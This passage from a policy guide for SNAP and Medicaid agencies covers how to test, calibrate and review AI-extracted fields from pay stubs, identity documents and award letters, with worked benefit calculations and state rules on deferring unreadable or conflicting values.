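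The 300 fields must be gross pay fields from 300 different stubs. Fifteen packets with 20 fields each also contain 300 fields, but they provide very little evidence about gross pay. If the agency wants the same assurance about handwritten stubs, it needs a separate 300 of those. A small agency may have to pool documents with other agencies to get that many.

### Testing the confidence scores

To test calibration, staff group the test fields by confidence score and count how many in each group are right. A made-up result might look like this:

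| Confidence score | Fields tested | Average score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | 600 | 98% | 94% |
| 80% to 94% | 250 | 88% | 86% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 65% | 70% |

In the top group, the scores predict 12 errors, but the software made 36. An agency that accepted those fields without review would get three times as many errors as it expected.

Confidence scores must be calibrated and also separate right fields from wrong ones. Software that gives every field a score of 97% is perfectly calibrated if 97% of the fields are right, but its scores can't help anyone decide which fields to check.

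Many products now use language models, which can generate a confidence score with each value. Jin and colleagues, who also work at OCBC, tested how often a correct field gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Across three sets of documents and two models, the result was between 55% and 74%. One model mistook the print timestamp for the invoice date and gave it a confidence of 94%. Asking a model the same question five times helped little, because it often repeated its wrong answer.

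The OCBC team then trained a separate program to score each field. The score depends on whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears, whether the format makes sense and whether a second model gives the same answer. The time stamp scored 8%. If the agency allows errors in up to 10% of accepted fields, this program could clear 49% to 72% of fields without review, compared with at most 7% using the models' own signals. But a 10% error rate is far too high for gross pay. With a limit of 5%, the strictest that Jin and colleagues report, the program cleared only 28% to 68%.

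The agency can also correct the scores. If fields with a score of 98% turn out to be right 94% of the time, it can treat a 98% as a 94%. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, applied this kind of correction to scores for invoice fields read by GPT-4o, an older model. It cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 19.9 percentage points to 3.4. The scores were well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text, so an employer's name may need a different cut-off from gross pay.

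Kumar works for a software vendor and tested only 267 fields. Of the 214 fields (80%) with the highest scores, 99.1% were right, so about two were wrong. By the same reasoning as in the 300-field example, the true error rate could be close to 3%.

A score correction made for one kind of document may fail on another. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, accepted fields with a corrected score of at least 90%. On familiar kinds of documents, 94.5% of the accepted values were right. That fell to 81.9% on one unfamiliar form. On another it was 97.7%, but only 16% of the fields reached the cut-off. Using about 120 labelled fields from each new form greatly improved the scores for whether the software had found the right place on the page. Labelling 120 fields is a modest amount of work, but this result doesn't show that it would be enough to correct the scores for the values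 themselves.

The scores also need testing by group. Suppose 1,000 fields each have a score of 95%, and 950 of them are right. The scores look perfectly calibrated overall, but accuracy could be 96% for the 900 fields from printed pay stubs and only 86% for the 100 from handwritten ones. A single cut-off that let all these fields skip review would then miss errors in 14% of the handwritten fields, compared with 4% of the printed ones.

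Comparing two models' answers is an alternative to using scores. Hsu and colleagues accepted a page automatically if two models agreed on everything and sent it to a person if they didn't. This raised accuracy on the cognitive tests from 88% to 97.5%, and people handled about 36% of the pages. However, both models came from OpenAI, and similar models can make the same mistake. If both read the year-to-date total as two weeks' pay and agree on everything else, the page is accepted without a person checking it.

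### CHAI's confidence bands

CHAI's guide to existing Medicaid cases includes confidence bands that a vendor might offer as a ready-made rule. A case proceeds at 95% or above, goes to a person for review between 80% and 94%, and is considered unclear and in need of more information below 80%. CHAI gives these numbers as an example for matching identities, and again in a list of ideas for sorting cases by confidence in a person's eligibility. It doesn't propose them for extracted fields or present evidence for the cut-offs.

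Even with perfect calibration, fields with a score of exactly 95% are wrong one time in 20, so if an agency accepted 10,000 gross pay fields with that score, 500 would be wrong. The top band as a whole would have a lower error rate because many of its scores would be above 95%. If the band's scores averaged 99%, 100 of 10,000 fields would be wrong. The agency would have to find that average in its own test because it can't be worked out from the bands.

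The lowest band is a poor fit for document reading because a low score may mean only that the software had difficulty reading a pay stub that a caseworker could read easily. Someone should open the image before the agency asks the applicant for anything, since each extra request adds a deadline that an eligible person might miss.

### What a check is worth

The right cut-off depends on the harm an error would do and the cost of catching it. Checking a field pays when

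(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the field is right, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, L is the harm of an error and c is the cost of a check. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors, an error does $200 of harm and a check costs $2. The chance of an error then has to exceed 2 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%. Every field with less than a 98.75% chance of being right needs review, so a cut-off of 95% would be much too low.

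| Harm of an error | Errors that reviewers catch | Check the field if its chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | 87.5% |
| $200 | 80% | 98.75% |
| $619 | 80% | 99.6% |
| $200 | 40% | 97.5% |

In the pay stub example, the household loses $619 over six months. When an error does that much harm, hardly any software is accurate enough to go unchecked.

As the last row shows, the formula gives fewer checks when reviewers miss more errors, because each check achieves less. An agency could use careless reviewing as a reason to stop reviewing, when it should be fixing the review. It also has to measure the catch rate, for instance by planting known errors, instead of assuming 80%. Checks also vary in how long they take. Most of the time goes on opening the document and finding the right place, so once a caseworker has the pay stub on screen to check gross pay, checking the pay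 date adds very little time.

A dollar figure leaves out much of the harm an error causes. Losing $200 of food benefits is worse for a household with no savings than overpaying $200 is for a state. A Medicaid error can lead to a cancelled operation, which no benefit amount reflects. The figure also leaves out the hours someone spends on the phone trying to correct the mistake, and the person's legal right to the benefit.

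The agency also has to count applicants' losses as well as its own, since a wrongful denial can save a state money. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding where to add checks than for justifying removing them from a field where an error could make someone lose benefits or coverage.

### Three review policies compared

An agency can have a person check every field, only those below a confidence threshold, or every field that could cause an adverse action. The last policy works only if it covers every field whose misreading could lead to a denial, a smaller benefit or a later demand for repayment. It must cover these fields even when the case is on track for approval, because otherwise nobody would check the $814.00 stub.

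Suppose 1,000 applications have 20 extracted fields each, and six of the 20 can affect the benefit. The software extracts 99% of fields correctly, so it makes 60 errors in the fields that can affect the benefit and 140 in the others. One field in ten of each kind falls below the threshold, and these low-scoring fields contain 60% of the errors. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the fields they check, and each check costs $2.

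| Policy | Checks | Cost | Errors left in fields that affect benefits | Errors left in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 60 | 140 |
| Every field | 20,000 | $40,000 | 12 | 28 |
| Fields below the threshold | 2,000 | $4,000 | 31 | 73 |
| Every field that could cause an adverse action | 6,000 | $12,000 | 12 | 140 |
| Every such field, plus other fields below the threshold | 7,400 | $14,800 | 12 | 73 |

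In theory, checking every field leaves the fewest errors, but reviewers who confirm thousands of harmless fields may stop looking closely and catch less than 80% of the errors. Checking every field makes sense during a trial, when the agency doesn't yet know where the software fails.

The threshold policy requires people to check few fields, but its success depends entirely on how well the scores predict errors. If the scores were no better than chance, the lowest-scoring tenth of fields would contain only a tenth of the errors, and 55 of the 60 important ones would remain. The OCBC results suggest that a language model's own confidence scores could be close to chance.

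Checking every field that could cause an adverse action costs $8,000 more than the threshold policy and prevents about 19 more errors in the fields that affect benefits, or roughly $420 per error. That is worth paying if a typical error costs a household $619, but not if it costs $200 and no other harm is counted. Because a dollar figure leaves out so much, an agency should start by checking every field that could cause an adverse action and use a threshold only for the remaining fields, as in the last row. It should also check a random sample of the high-scoring fields that nobody would otherwise check, to find errors that received high confidence scores.

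### Testing again after a change

A new model can make an old cut-off unsafe. Harikrishnan and colleagues replaced the model that extracted the values, Gemini 3 Flash, with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept the same scoring method and the same 90% cut-off. The share of accepted values that were right fell on every set of documents:

| Documents | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
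| Familiar types | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| First unfamiliar form | 81.9% | 72.5% |
| Second unfamiliar form | 97.7% | 89.8% |

An agency that buys document reading as an online service may not know when the vendor changes the model. The contract should require notice and time to test, and let the agency keep the old version until the new one passes. CHAI recommends testing for differences between groups before deployment, after major model updates and at regular intervals. Regular tests matter even if the software stays the same, because payroll companies redesign their pay stubs.

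A change to the model's instructions also calls for a new test. When Pather and colleagues improved their instructions, the score that gave common answers more weight rose by only 2% to 5%, while the score that weighted rare and common answers equally rose by over 60%. Anyone who checked only the first score would have missed most of the improvement, and could miss a decline in the same way. If a retest shows that the software now misreads gross pay more often on handwritten stubs, the agency can send all handwritten stubs to a caseworker while the vendor fixes the problem, without changing how it handles printed ones.

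## Checking income, identity and award data against the document

A caseworker checking a field should read the value on the document before looking at what the software extracted. Someone who sees $742 in the gross pay field and then searches the pay stub for $742 may find it next to "net pay" and confirm it, even though the software copied the number from the wrong line. Comparing digits won't reveal this kind of error, so the caseworker also needs to check labels and dates and do some simple arithmetic.

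### Income from a pay stub

Suppose a pay stub covers September 27 to October 10, 2026 and has a pay date of October 16. It shows 60 hours at $15.00, gross pay of $900.00, deductions of $158.00, net pay of $742.00 and gross pay for the year so far of $18,900.00. The caseworker can check it in six steps:

1. Find the gross pay. Software may take the net pay instead, especially if the stub shows it in larger type. Two sums settle the question: 60 hours at $15 comes to $900, and $900 minus $158 leaves $742.
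2. Separate this period's pay from the total for the year. Dividing $18,900 by $900 gives 21, a plausible number of two-week pay dates by mid-October. The division won't work so neatly for someone who had a raise or started in the spring, but a total far above hours times rate still comes from the wrong column.
3. Work out how often the employer pays. If the stub doesn't say, the software may guess. A 14-day period means pay every two weeks, while a period from the 1st to the 15th means pay twice a month.
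4. Check the pay date. Software may take the end of the pay period or the date of printing. Two stubs with the same pay date are often the same stub uploaded twice.
5. Add up the lines that make up gross pay. Software may extract "regular pay" and leave out overtime or tips. The stub may also list mileage or uniform money, which SNAP doesn't count as income if it reimburses work expenses on top of basic wages.
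6. Ask whether this stub represents the pay the household will get from now on. The extracted fields can't answer that.

A mistake about pay frequency is easy to miss because the pay amount is right. To calculate monthly income, Connecticut multiplies pay by 2.15 if it comes every two weeks and by 2 if it comes twice a month, so a $900 paycheck counts as either $1,935 or $1,800 a month. If a household member earns $900 every two weeks and the software records it as twice-monthly pay, the state overpays the household by about $32 a month, before any change in its housing deduction.

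The right multiplier also depends on the state. Texas multiplies two-week pay by 2.17, according to the Texas Administrative Code's *Projecting Future Household Income*, while Massachusetts uses 2.167, according to Mass Legal Services' *How does DTA calculate my income for each month?* For irregular pay, State of Oklahoma's *Converting to monthly income* has workers add up what the person received in each calendar month and average the months, without a multiplier. If a caseworker corrects the amount but leaves "every two weeks" on an irregular job, the record is still wrong.

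Checking overtime pay requires judgment as well as careful reading. Suppose the earner's next stub shows $1,125 because she covered a colleague's shifts. Averaging both stubs gives $2,176.88 a month, while using only the ordinary one gives $1,935, a difference that changes the benefit by about $58 a month. Under NCDHHS's *FNS 310 Budgeting New, Changed, Terminated Income* (2022), a North Carolina policy, when a full month of pay includes an unusual payment, caseworkers use only the representative payments. To apply a rule like that, the caseworker has to know why the second stub was higher, and may need to ask the earner.

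### What the net pay error does to the benefit

SNAP counts all wages and salaries as earned income, according to *§ 273.9 Income and deductions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. This includes wages that an employer diverts to pay a worker's rent, so the caseworker can't subtract them. A household's net income for SNAP also differs from the net pay on a pay stub. USDA defines net income as gross income minus the deductions that SNAP allows, which don't include the taxes on the stub.

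Section 273.10 of the regulations, also in the eCFR, sets out the calculation. The table applies it to a household of three that has no elderly or disabled member and pays $1,100 a month in rent and utilities. It uses the deductions and benefit amounts that USDA set for the 48 contiguous states starting October 1, 2026.

| Step | Gross pay, $900 | Net pay, $742 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (× 2.15) | $1,935.00 | $1,595.30 |
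| After the 20% earnings deduction | $1,548.00 | $1,276.24 |
| After the $217 standard deduction | $1,331.00 | $1,059.24 |
| Shelter deduction ($1,100 minus half the line above) | $434.50 | $570.38 |
| Income that counts | $896.50 | $488.86 |
| 30% of that income, rounded up | $269 | $147 |
| Monthly benefit ($808 minus the line above) | $539 | $661 |

The error overpays the household by $122 a month, or $732 over six months. About $82 of the monthly amount comes directly from the lower earnings, and the rest comes from the larger shelter deduction. The overpayment would be $82 if housing costs were low enough that the household got no shelter deduction, or high enough that both calculations reached the deduction's $769 cap. The cap doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member.

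For someone living alone, the same mistake can change the eligibility decision. The ordinary gross income limit for one person is $1,729 a month, which falls between the wrong figure of $1,595.30 and the right one of $1,935. With housing costs of $900, the wrong figure would give a person who should not qualify $99 a month in benefits. This limit doesn't apply to elderly or disabled people, or to those who qualify through certain other assistance programs.

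The household has little reason to notice an error in its favour, and the agency may later ask for the money back. Under the State of Connecticut's *Earned Income Deduction*, a household that failed to report earnings correctly or on time loses the 20% deduction when the state calculates the overpayment, which would make the debt larger. This household sent the right stub, so the case record needs to show that the software took the wrong number from it.

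Averaging several stubs reduces the effect of an error on one of them. If the software took gross pay from one $900 stub and net pay from another, the average would be $821 and the overpayment would be half as large. But software that confuses the two figures once will often do so on every stub with the same layout. USDA suggests targeted reviews, in which experienced staff check a single element, such as earned income, across many cases. An office that finds this error could recheck gross pay on every stub from that payroll company. It would have to exclude cases in the official payment error sample, which staff are not allowed to review until the sample results have gone to USDA.

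### Identity

SNAP agencies must verify the applicant's identity, but they have to accept any document that reasonably establishes it, including a school ID or a pay stub. The software therefore has to find names and dates in many layouts.

| Field | Typical machine error | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Records the "García" in Ana García López as a middle name | The application gives both surnames |
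| Accents and hyphens | Turns "Núñez" into "Nu ez" | A gap inside the name, or a data match that finds nobody |
| Date format | Reads 03/04/1985 as March 4 when the issuer meant April 3 | Another date on the document starts with a number above 12 |
| Digits | Turns a birth year of 1957 into 1975 | The photograph, or an age given elsewhere in the case |
| Owner | Attaches a father's pay stub to his son of the same name | A different address, employer or Social Security number |

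The caseworker should start with the last row, because the amount on a pay stub is irrelevant if the stub belongs to someone else. A matching name isn't enough if relatives share it, and a father and son with the same name may well live at the same address. The last digits of the Social Security number, if the stub shows them, are therefore better evidence than the name and address together.

Even within one household, the reviewer needs to know whose pay stub it is. SNAP excludes the earnings of a high school student under 18 who lives with a parent, so a $900 stub adds $1,935 to monthly income if it belongs to a parent and nothing if it belongs to her 17-year-old daughter in high school. The software could read every number on the daughter's stub correctly and still cause a large underpayment by attributing the stub to her mother.

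A wrong birth year can do similar damage even when the income fields are correct. Reading 1957 as 1975 makes a person in their late sixties appear to be about 51. Unless the person also counts as disabled, the rules engine then applies the gross income limit, caps the shelter deduction, and disallows the deduction for medical costs.

States must send applicants' Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration for verification, which should catch many transposed digits. A failed match doesn't show where the mistake was made, so the caseworker should compare the number with the card or application before asking the applicant to explain. The state can't delay benefits for an otherwise eligible household solely to verify the number.

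USDA's *SNAP System Integrity Review Tool* (2022), a checklist for state eligibility systems, includes a question about whether a system treats households with different types of last names the same. It also covers searches for people who have applied twice or already belong to another case. If AI extraction drops a surname, these searches can miss a duplicate application, and if it gets a birth date wrong, they can mistake two relatives for one person.

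An agency may reasonably tell caseworkers to double-check accented or double surnames if its tests show that the software misreads them. It should not demand extra documents from people with such names. Federal rules bar verification standards based on ethnic background or national origin, and a caseworker can correct the software's error using the document image already in the case.

### Award letters

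An award letter may contain several correct amounts that apply to different months or serve different purposes. The caseworker first checks who receives the award and which program pays it. Social Security is unearned income, so the 20% earnings deduction doesn't apply. If the software classifies a letter showing $1,400 a month in Social Security as proof of wages, the rules engine deducts $280 from that income and the calculated benefit is about $84 too high.

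The reviewer next checks that the extracted amount is the one before deductions. Suppose the letter shows a monthly benefit of $1,400, a Medicare premium of $200 and a deposit of $1,200. Software may extract the deposit, because it is the amount the person will receive. SNAP starts from $1,400 and treats the premium as a medical expense. An elderly or disabled person can deduct the part of their medical costs above $35 a month. The effect of the error depends on whether someone also enters the premium. The table assumes that the person has no other medical costs and gets no shelter deduction.

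| Entered in the case | Income after the medical deduction | Effect on the monthly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,400 benefit and $200 premium | $1,235 | Correct |
| $1,200 deposit, no premium | $1,200 | About $11 too high |
| $1,200 deposit and $200 premium | $1,035 | $60 too high |
| $1,400 benefit, no premium | $1,400 | About $50 too low |

If a caseworker corrects the benefit from $1,200 to $1,400 but doesn't add the premium, an overpayment of about $11 becomes an underpayment of about $50. The caseworker therefore needs to check both fields together. This mistake is more likely if the screen shows only the benefit amount, perhaps because the software gave it a low confidence score.

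Some deductions do reduce income. If Social Security withholds $100 a month to recover an earlier Social Security overpayment, SNAP generally doesn't count that $100. With the $200 premium as well, the letter would show a benefit of $1,400 and a deposit of $1,100, but the income for SNAP would be $1,300, which may not appear in the letter. To calculate it, the caseworker has to know the reason for each deduction.

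Back payments cause larger errors. A person who waited six months for a decision might get a letter announcing a payment of $8,400 and then $1,400 a month. If the software records $8,400 as the monthly amount, the applicant would probably be denied. The caseworker can look for words such as "past due" and for the months the payment covers, or notice that $8,400 is six times $1,400. SNAP counts a one-time back payment as an asset in the month it arrives, not as income. The payment may still affect eligibility, because households with an elderly or disabled member face a $4,750 asset limit unless exempt from the asset test.

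The last check is whether the amount in the letter is in effect. Software may mistake the date at the top of the letter for the date the new amount starts, but a letter sent in December may announce a change for January. An old letter can also pass every other check. If the case contains two letters from the same program, the caseworker should compare their effective dates, not their upload dates, because applicants don't always send the newest letter last. If there is only one letter, its age is the main sign that the amount may be out of date, and a recent bank deposit or data match may show that it has changed.

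### Designing the review screen

A computer can do some of these checks before a caseworker opens the case. If the software extracts $742 as gross pay, $158 as deductions and $742 as net pay, the three numbers can't all be right, and a simple rule can flag them. Another rule can flag a pay date that falls before the pay period begins. These rules work only if the software extracts the extra fields they need, such as net pay, which SNAP doesn't need to calculate the benefit.

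For the checks that remain, the simplest screen shows the document image beside editable fields, as the federal prototype does. The caseworker can see the whole pay stub, including any overtime, but has to search it for each value. Because the software has already filled in the fields, this design encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong.

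A second design highlights the text from which the software took each value. Reviewers don't have to search for the value, and they can catch the net pay error if the highlighted area includes the label "net pay". If the screen zooms in on the digits alone, reviewers see a legible $742 but not the label showing that it is the wrong number. Highlighting also draws attention away from lines the software missed, so it is a poor way to find omitted overtime.

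The third design hides the extracted value until the caseworker has typed their own, so they can't confirm the software's number out of habit. When the caseworker enters $900, the system compares it with the extracted $742, and the mismatch prompts a second look. The design still fails if the caseworker makes the same mistake as the software, which is more likely if the field is labeled "pay" instead of "gross pay before taxes and deductions".

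An agency should time its own staff on each design, because the differences in checking time depend on the documents and the case system. Suppose opening a document takes 20 seconds and the caseworker checks six fields. Checking a field takes 10 seconds with the side-by-side design, 5 with highlighting and 15 if the caseworker types the value. One in 20 typed values differs from the software's and takes another 30 seconds to resolve.

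| Screen | Time per document | Time per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Image beside editable fields | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Source text highlighted | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| Value hidden until the worker types one | 119 seconds | 33 hours |
| Two fields typed, four highlighted | 73 seconds | 20 hours |

On these assumptions, hiding every value takes 19 more hours per 1,000 documents than highlighting. That could be worthwhile if it prevented even a few errors of $732 each. The combination in the last row is a better starting point for most agencies, with gross pay and the pay date as the typed fields. A pay stub often has several numbers that could plausibly belong in either field, so an independent reading is most useful for these two and much less useful for the employer's name.

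Vendors' descriptions help little in estimating these times. Nava Labs' *Document Analyzer*, for example, presents an experimental document reader meant to save caseworkers time, but gives no measurements. Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder* describes a browser extension that runs beside Washington, DC's case system. It flags missing, duplicate or mismatched addresses and people who may have been left out of the household by mistake, but doesn't change the file. Before building it, the team watched caseworkers in more than 60 sessions and saw some spend an hour on one case, tracking each person's information on paper.

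Code for America reports that processing time fell by around 13% in a four-week pilot with seven caseworkers and four supervisors. It mentions no comparison group, and the extension doesn't read documents, so the figure can't predict how much time a new review screen would save. Caseworkers also felt they made more accurate determinations the first time, which is encouraging but isn't a count of errors. The pilot suggests that showing a caseworker exactly where two entries disagree can save time. The design with hidden values does this for a pay figure.

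### Does the document verify the fact?

Once the extracted value matches the document, the caseworker still has to decide whether the document verifies the fact the program needs. For SNAP, that fact is the income the household can expect during its approval period. Under the eCFR, agencies may use income from the past 30 days as an indicator, or from a longer period if pay fluctuates, but they may not automatically assume that past income will continue. The eCFR gives out-of-date pay stubs as an example of insufficient proof.

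Software can extract a figure correctly from a document that doesn't prove what the agency needs to know. Suppose a court order requires a parent to pay $400 a month in child support to a child in another household, and the software extracts $400 without error. The order proves what the parent owes, but SNAP adjusts income for what the parent actually pays, so federal rules bar the agency from accepting the order as proof of the payments. If the parent has been paying $250, the caseworker needs payment records to establish that amount.

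The USDA checklist also covers whether a system records when a job started or stopped and whether the income should continue. These should be separate questions on the review screen, so that clicking "confirm" records only that the number matches the pay stub.

The interview is the natural time to ask about the extracted pay, because federal rules require the interviewer to explore unclear and incomplete information with the household, not simply review the application. With the figure on screen, the caseworker can ask whether $900 is a normal paycheck and whether anything has changed. If doubt remains, the caseworker can call the employer but should avoid revealing that the household has applied for SNAP.

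Suppose the household applies in late November with the October 16 stub, but the employer has since cut the earner's hours from 60 to 40, which reduces her monthly earnings to $1,290. An agency that correctly reads $900 from the stub and budgets $1,935 a month underpays the household by at least $155 a month. That is nearly twice the $82 overpayment the net pay error would have caused.

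## Handling unreadable, missing and conflicting values

A caseworker can't confirm a pay figure that the software failed to read or that the stub doesn't show. The agency then has to defer the value until someone resolves the doubt, and who should do that depends on what caused the doubt.

### Four reasons to defer a value

| Problem | Example | Who resolves it, and how | What the system must not do meanwhile |
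|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't read the value | A fold runs through the gross pay | A caseworker, from the image | Guess, or ask for a new copy before anyone has looked |
| The document omits the value | The photo cuts off the pay period | A caseworker, from the rest of the case or a data match, then the applicant or employer | Enter zero |
| Two sources disagree | A stub and a wage database show different pay | A caseworker, from the dates and employers, then the applicant | Average the figures, add them or pick the higher one |
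| The value is clear but its meaning isn't | A bank statement shows $300 a month from a relative | A caseworker who knows the program's rules, after asking the applicant | Choose the closest category |

A person can often read a value that the software cannot. The agency must make sure that the software leaves such a field blank, because the models tested on South African maternity forms sometimes made up a value instead. CHAI's enrollment guide is inconsistent about the next step. In one example, the system asks the applicant for clarification if the confidence score for an extracted income is below 80%. Elsewhere in the guide, documents that fail automated verification go to a person. The second approach is better because it avoids asking applicants about values that a reviewer can read.

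If the document omits a value, the field should stay empty. *Financial Eligibility Verification Requirements and Flexibilities* (2024), a CMS bulletin for state Medicaid agencies, warns that someone who leaves every income field blank has not claimed to have no income. Even someone who ticks the "not employed" box has only claimed to have no earnings, and may still have Social Security or other unearned income.

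Under the eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, if an employer won't cooperate and no other source can supply a missing income figure, the SNAP worker sets one from the best available information. If someone outside the household ignores a request for proof, the agency can't find the household ineligible for that reason. Medicaid agencies must be able to accept a person's own statement, case by case, when documents don't exist or aren't reasonably available, such as after a natural disaster. This exception doesn't cover documents that the Medicaid statute specifically requires, such as proof of citizenship.

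A confidence score doesn't help when the meaning of a value is unclear. The software may report 99% confidence in its reading of the $300 deposit, but the caseworker must still find out whether it was a loan, which SNAP doesn't count, or a gift, which it may count. Medicaid's new work rule will produce harder cases. It exempts people whose health conditions "significantly impair" their ability to work, and even a legible doctor's note may not settle whether someone qualifies. Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy give these decisions as a leading example of work that is risky to assign to AI, in an article summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). CHAI advises agencies to decide how foreseeable cases will be interpreted, and by whom, before they introduce the software. Otherwise two caseworkers may treat the same deposit differently.

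### Safe defaults

CHAI's guide to existing Medicaid cases lists safe defaults for missing or conflicting data: pause, ask for clarification, or send the case to a person. It adds, "Never default to denial." When missing or 60-day-old wage data blocks an automatic disenrollment, the system labels the case "Data Uncertain – Review Required".

Taken literally, the 60-day trigger would apply to most of the wage data that states use because, according to CMS, employers' quarterly wage reports typically become available one or two quarters later. That is acceptable if the trigger only blocks terminations. It can't also block approvals, because CMS doesn't let a state reject wage data and demand documents solely because the data is old. The system therefore needs to let the state rely on an old record that supports eligibility, but require a caseworker to look into the record if it suggests that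 the person earns too much.

While a caseworker investigates a deferred value, someone who already has Medicaid keeps their coverage, but a new applicant gets nothing. A long delay therefore does the applicant much the same harm as a denial, without a notice that explains how to appeal. Each deferred value needs a named worker or team and a deadline for them to act.

### A pay stub and a wage database that disagree

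Suppose a single adult applies for Medicaid in early November. She reports income of $1,600 a month and uploads a recent pay stub that supports it, but the state's wage database shows $2,300 a month for an earlier quarter.

Medicaid's test for such conflicts is called reasonable compatibility. Under the eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*, the applicant's figure and the database figure are compatible if both are above the income limit or both are at or below it. The state must then decide the case without asking for more information, even if the amounts differ. In 2024, the limit for one adult was $1,669.15 a month, so $1,600 and $1,650 would have been compatible. The limit has risen since then but is still between $1,600 and $2,300, so this applicant's figures are not compatible.

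States may also allow a margin between the two figures. A margin of 10% of the applicant's $1,600 would allow the database figure to be up to $160 higher, but the actual gap is $700.

The state must now ask the applicant for an explanation or other information. It can't deny her on the wage record alone. If she doesn't answer within a "reasonable period", which the regulation doesn't define in days, the state can deny the application but must give her notice and the right to a hearing.

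Before contacting her, the caseworker should confirm that the software read the stub correctly, since a misread figure can look like a conflict. The year-to-date total may then explain the gap. Suppose the stub runs to the end of October:

| What happened | Year-to-date pay on the stub |
|---|---|
| The employer cut her pay from $2,300 to $1,600 a month in July | $20,200 |
| She earned $1,600 a month all year, plus $700 from a second job | $16,000 |

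The employers named in the wage record can help confirm which figure is right. If the total is $20,200, the caseworker only needs her to confirm that her hours or pay fell. If it is $16,000, the caseworker needs to find out whether she still has the second job. CMS requires states to limit their requests to the income in dispute, so the caseworker cannot demand all her financial records.

A state may accept an applicant's explanation for conflicting values without further proof. CMS cites job loss and reduced hours or overtime as explanations that some states accept, and many states put a checkbox for them on the application. Agencies that use the checkbox can resolve the conflict before it reaches a caseworker.

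States can also rank their data sources in advance. If a commercial payroll database shows that an applicant earned $1,610 last month, a state that ranks recent data above quarterly reports could disregard the $2,300 from a quarterly report and approve her. The state needs a reasonable basis for the ranking and must document it. A state without a ranking has to contact the applicant if any of its sources conflicts with the income she reported, so each added database can create more deferrals.

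Automatically averaging or adding the two figures would give the wrong result. She earned $1,600 that month, but the average is $1,950, which is over the limit, and adding them as if they came from two jobs gives $3,900. CMS bars states from adding together two databases' figures for the same job.

### The same conflict in SNAP

For SNAP, the caseworker has to determine the amount of income as well as whether it falls under a limit. For a household of three, counting $2,300 instead of $1,600 would lower the benefit by $168 a month, before any change in its housing deduction. When a household is applying, the caseworker can ask about the difference at the interview and use the recent pay stub if it reflects the pay the household can expect.

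Different rules apply if the wage record turns up after the agency has approved the household. In SNAP, information is "unclear" if staff can't readily tell how it affects the household's benefits. Massachusetts DTA's *OLGT 2021-96* (2021), a notice from the state's SNAP agency, requires staff to follow up on unclear information if it is less than 60 days old and the household had to report it, or if it seems to conflict significantly with the information used to approve the case. DTA's *OLGT 2022-56* (2022) confirms that staff must send a formal request when a client presents significantly conflicting information.

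The State of Colorado's *SNAP Request for Contact (RFC)*, by contrast, requires information to be less than 60 days old before a worker sends this kind of request. The $2,300 from an earlier quarter would probably be too old in Colorado but could require follow-up in Massachusetts. If a vendor sold the same conflict rule to both states, the rule would be wrong for one of them.

States also differ in how they contact the household. Colorado's workers first try a data match, a third party such as the employer, and the household itself. Under Missouri DSS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual*, workers phone first and write only if they can't reach anyone. Calling first is sensible because a two-minute conversation about reduced hours can replace a letter and a deadline. According to LSNC, a legal aid group, California counties must send a form for certain third-party information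 that gives the household 10 days to respond.

### How deferral uses up the deadline

SNAP applicants get at least 10 days to supply proof, and the agency normally has 30 days to process an application. If a caseworker first opens a blurred pay stub on day 25 and asks for another, the applicant has until at least day 35 to send it. To stay within both limits, the agency has to send its request by day 20.

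The agency can deny an application early if the household refuses to cooperate, but under the eCFR, a household has refused only if it is able to cooperate and clearly shows that it won't. If there is any question whether the household merely failed to cooperate, the agency can't deny the application for refusal and has to help. An unreadable upload shows that the household tried to cooperate, so software should never code it as a refusal.

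Households in immediate need get a faster process called expedited service. In Maryland, they must receive a month's benefits by the seventh calendar day after they apply, according to the State of Maryland. Agencies normally require proof before approval, but the State of Connecticut's *Verifications* makes an exception for expedited service. A system that holds every case with an unverified pay field would therefore delay benefits for these households.

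Connecticut also tells workers not to delay expedited SNAP because another program is still pending. If SNAP and Medicaid share an uploaded pay stub, a deferral for one program shouldn't delay the other. Connecticut's seven-day period starts later if the agency misses the household's urgent need at first. An income misread as too high could therefore leave a household without a week of food, even though the agency would not officially be late.

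Under the State of Connecticut's *Reapplication After Expedited Service*, a household that received expedited service but didn't complete the postponed steps, such as sending proof, generally faces the ordinary 30-day process when it reapplies. If the household sent the proof but nobody opened it, the agency could wrongly deny expedited service the next time.

### When the review queue is short of staff

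Suppose an agency receives 4,000 documents each working day and defers 15% of them. At eight minutes each, the 600 deferred documents take 80 staff hours a day. If each worker can spend six hours a day on them, the agency needs 14 workers for this task alone.

If it provides only 60 hours, staff finish 450 documents a day and the backlog grows by 150. The table assumes they work through documents in the order received.

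| Working days since the shortage began | Documents waiting | Wait for a new document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 3 working days |
| 20 | 3,000 | 7 working days |
| 40 | 6,000 | 13 working days |

After 20 days, the wait alone exceeds the seven-calendar-day limit for expedited service. After 40, it takes up more than half of SNAP's 30-day limit. If the caseworker then finds that a page is missing and gives the applicant 10 days to send it, almost no time is left to decide the case.

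A delay in reviewing a document can become a procedural denial, which is a denial for incomplete paperwork rather than a finding that the person doesn't qualify. Suppose an applicant sends a legible pay stub on day 1, the software can't read it, and it is still awaiting review on day 30. A program that checks only whether someone has verified the income will treat the proof as missing and close the case. Indiana's "failure to cooperate" notices didn't show whether an applicant had sent proof that was still unread or had sent nothing. The case system should record whether the agency or the applicant has to act next, and block any denial for missing proof while the case contains an unopened document.

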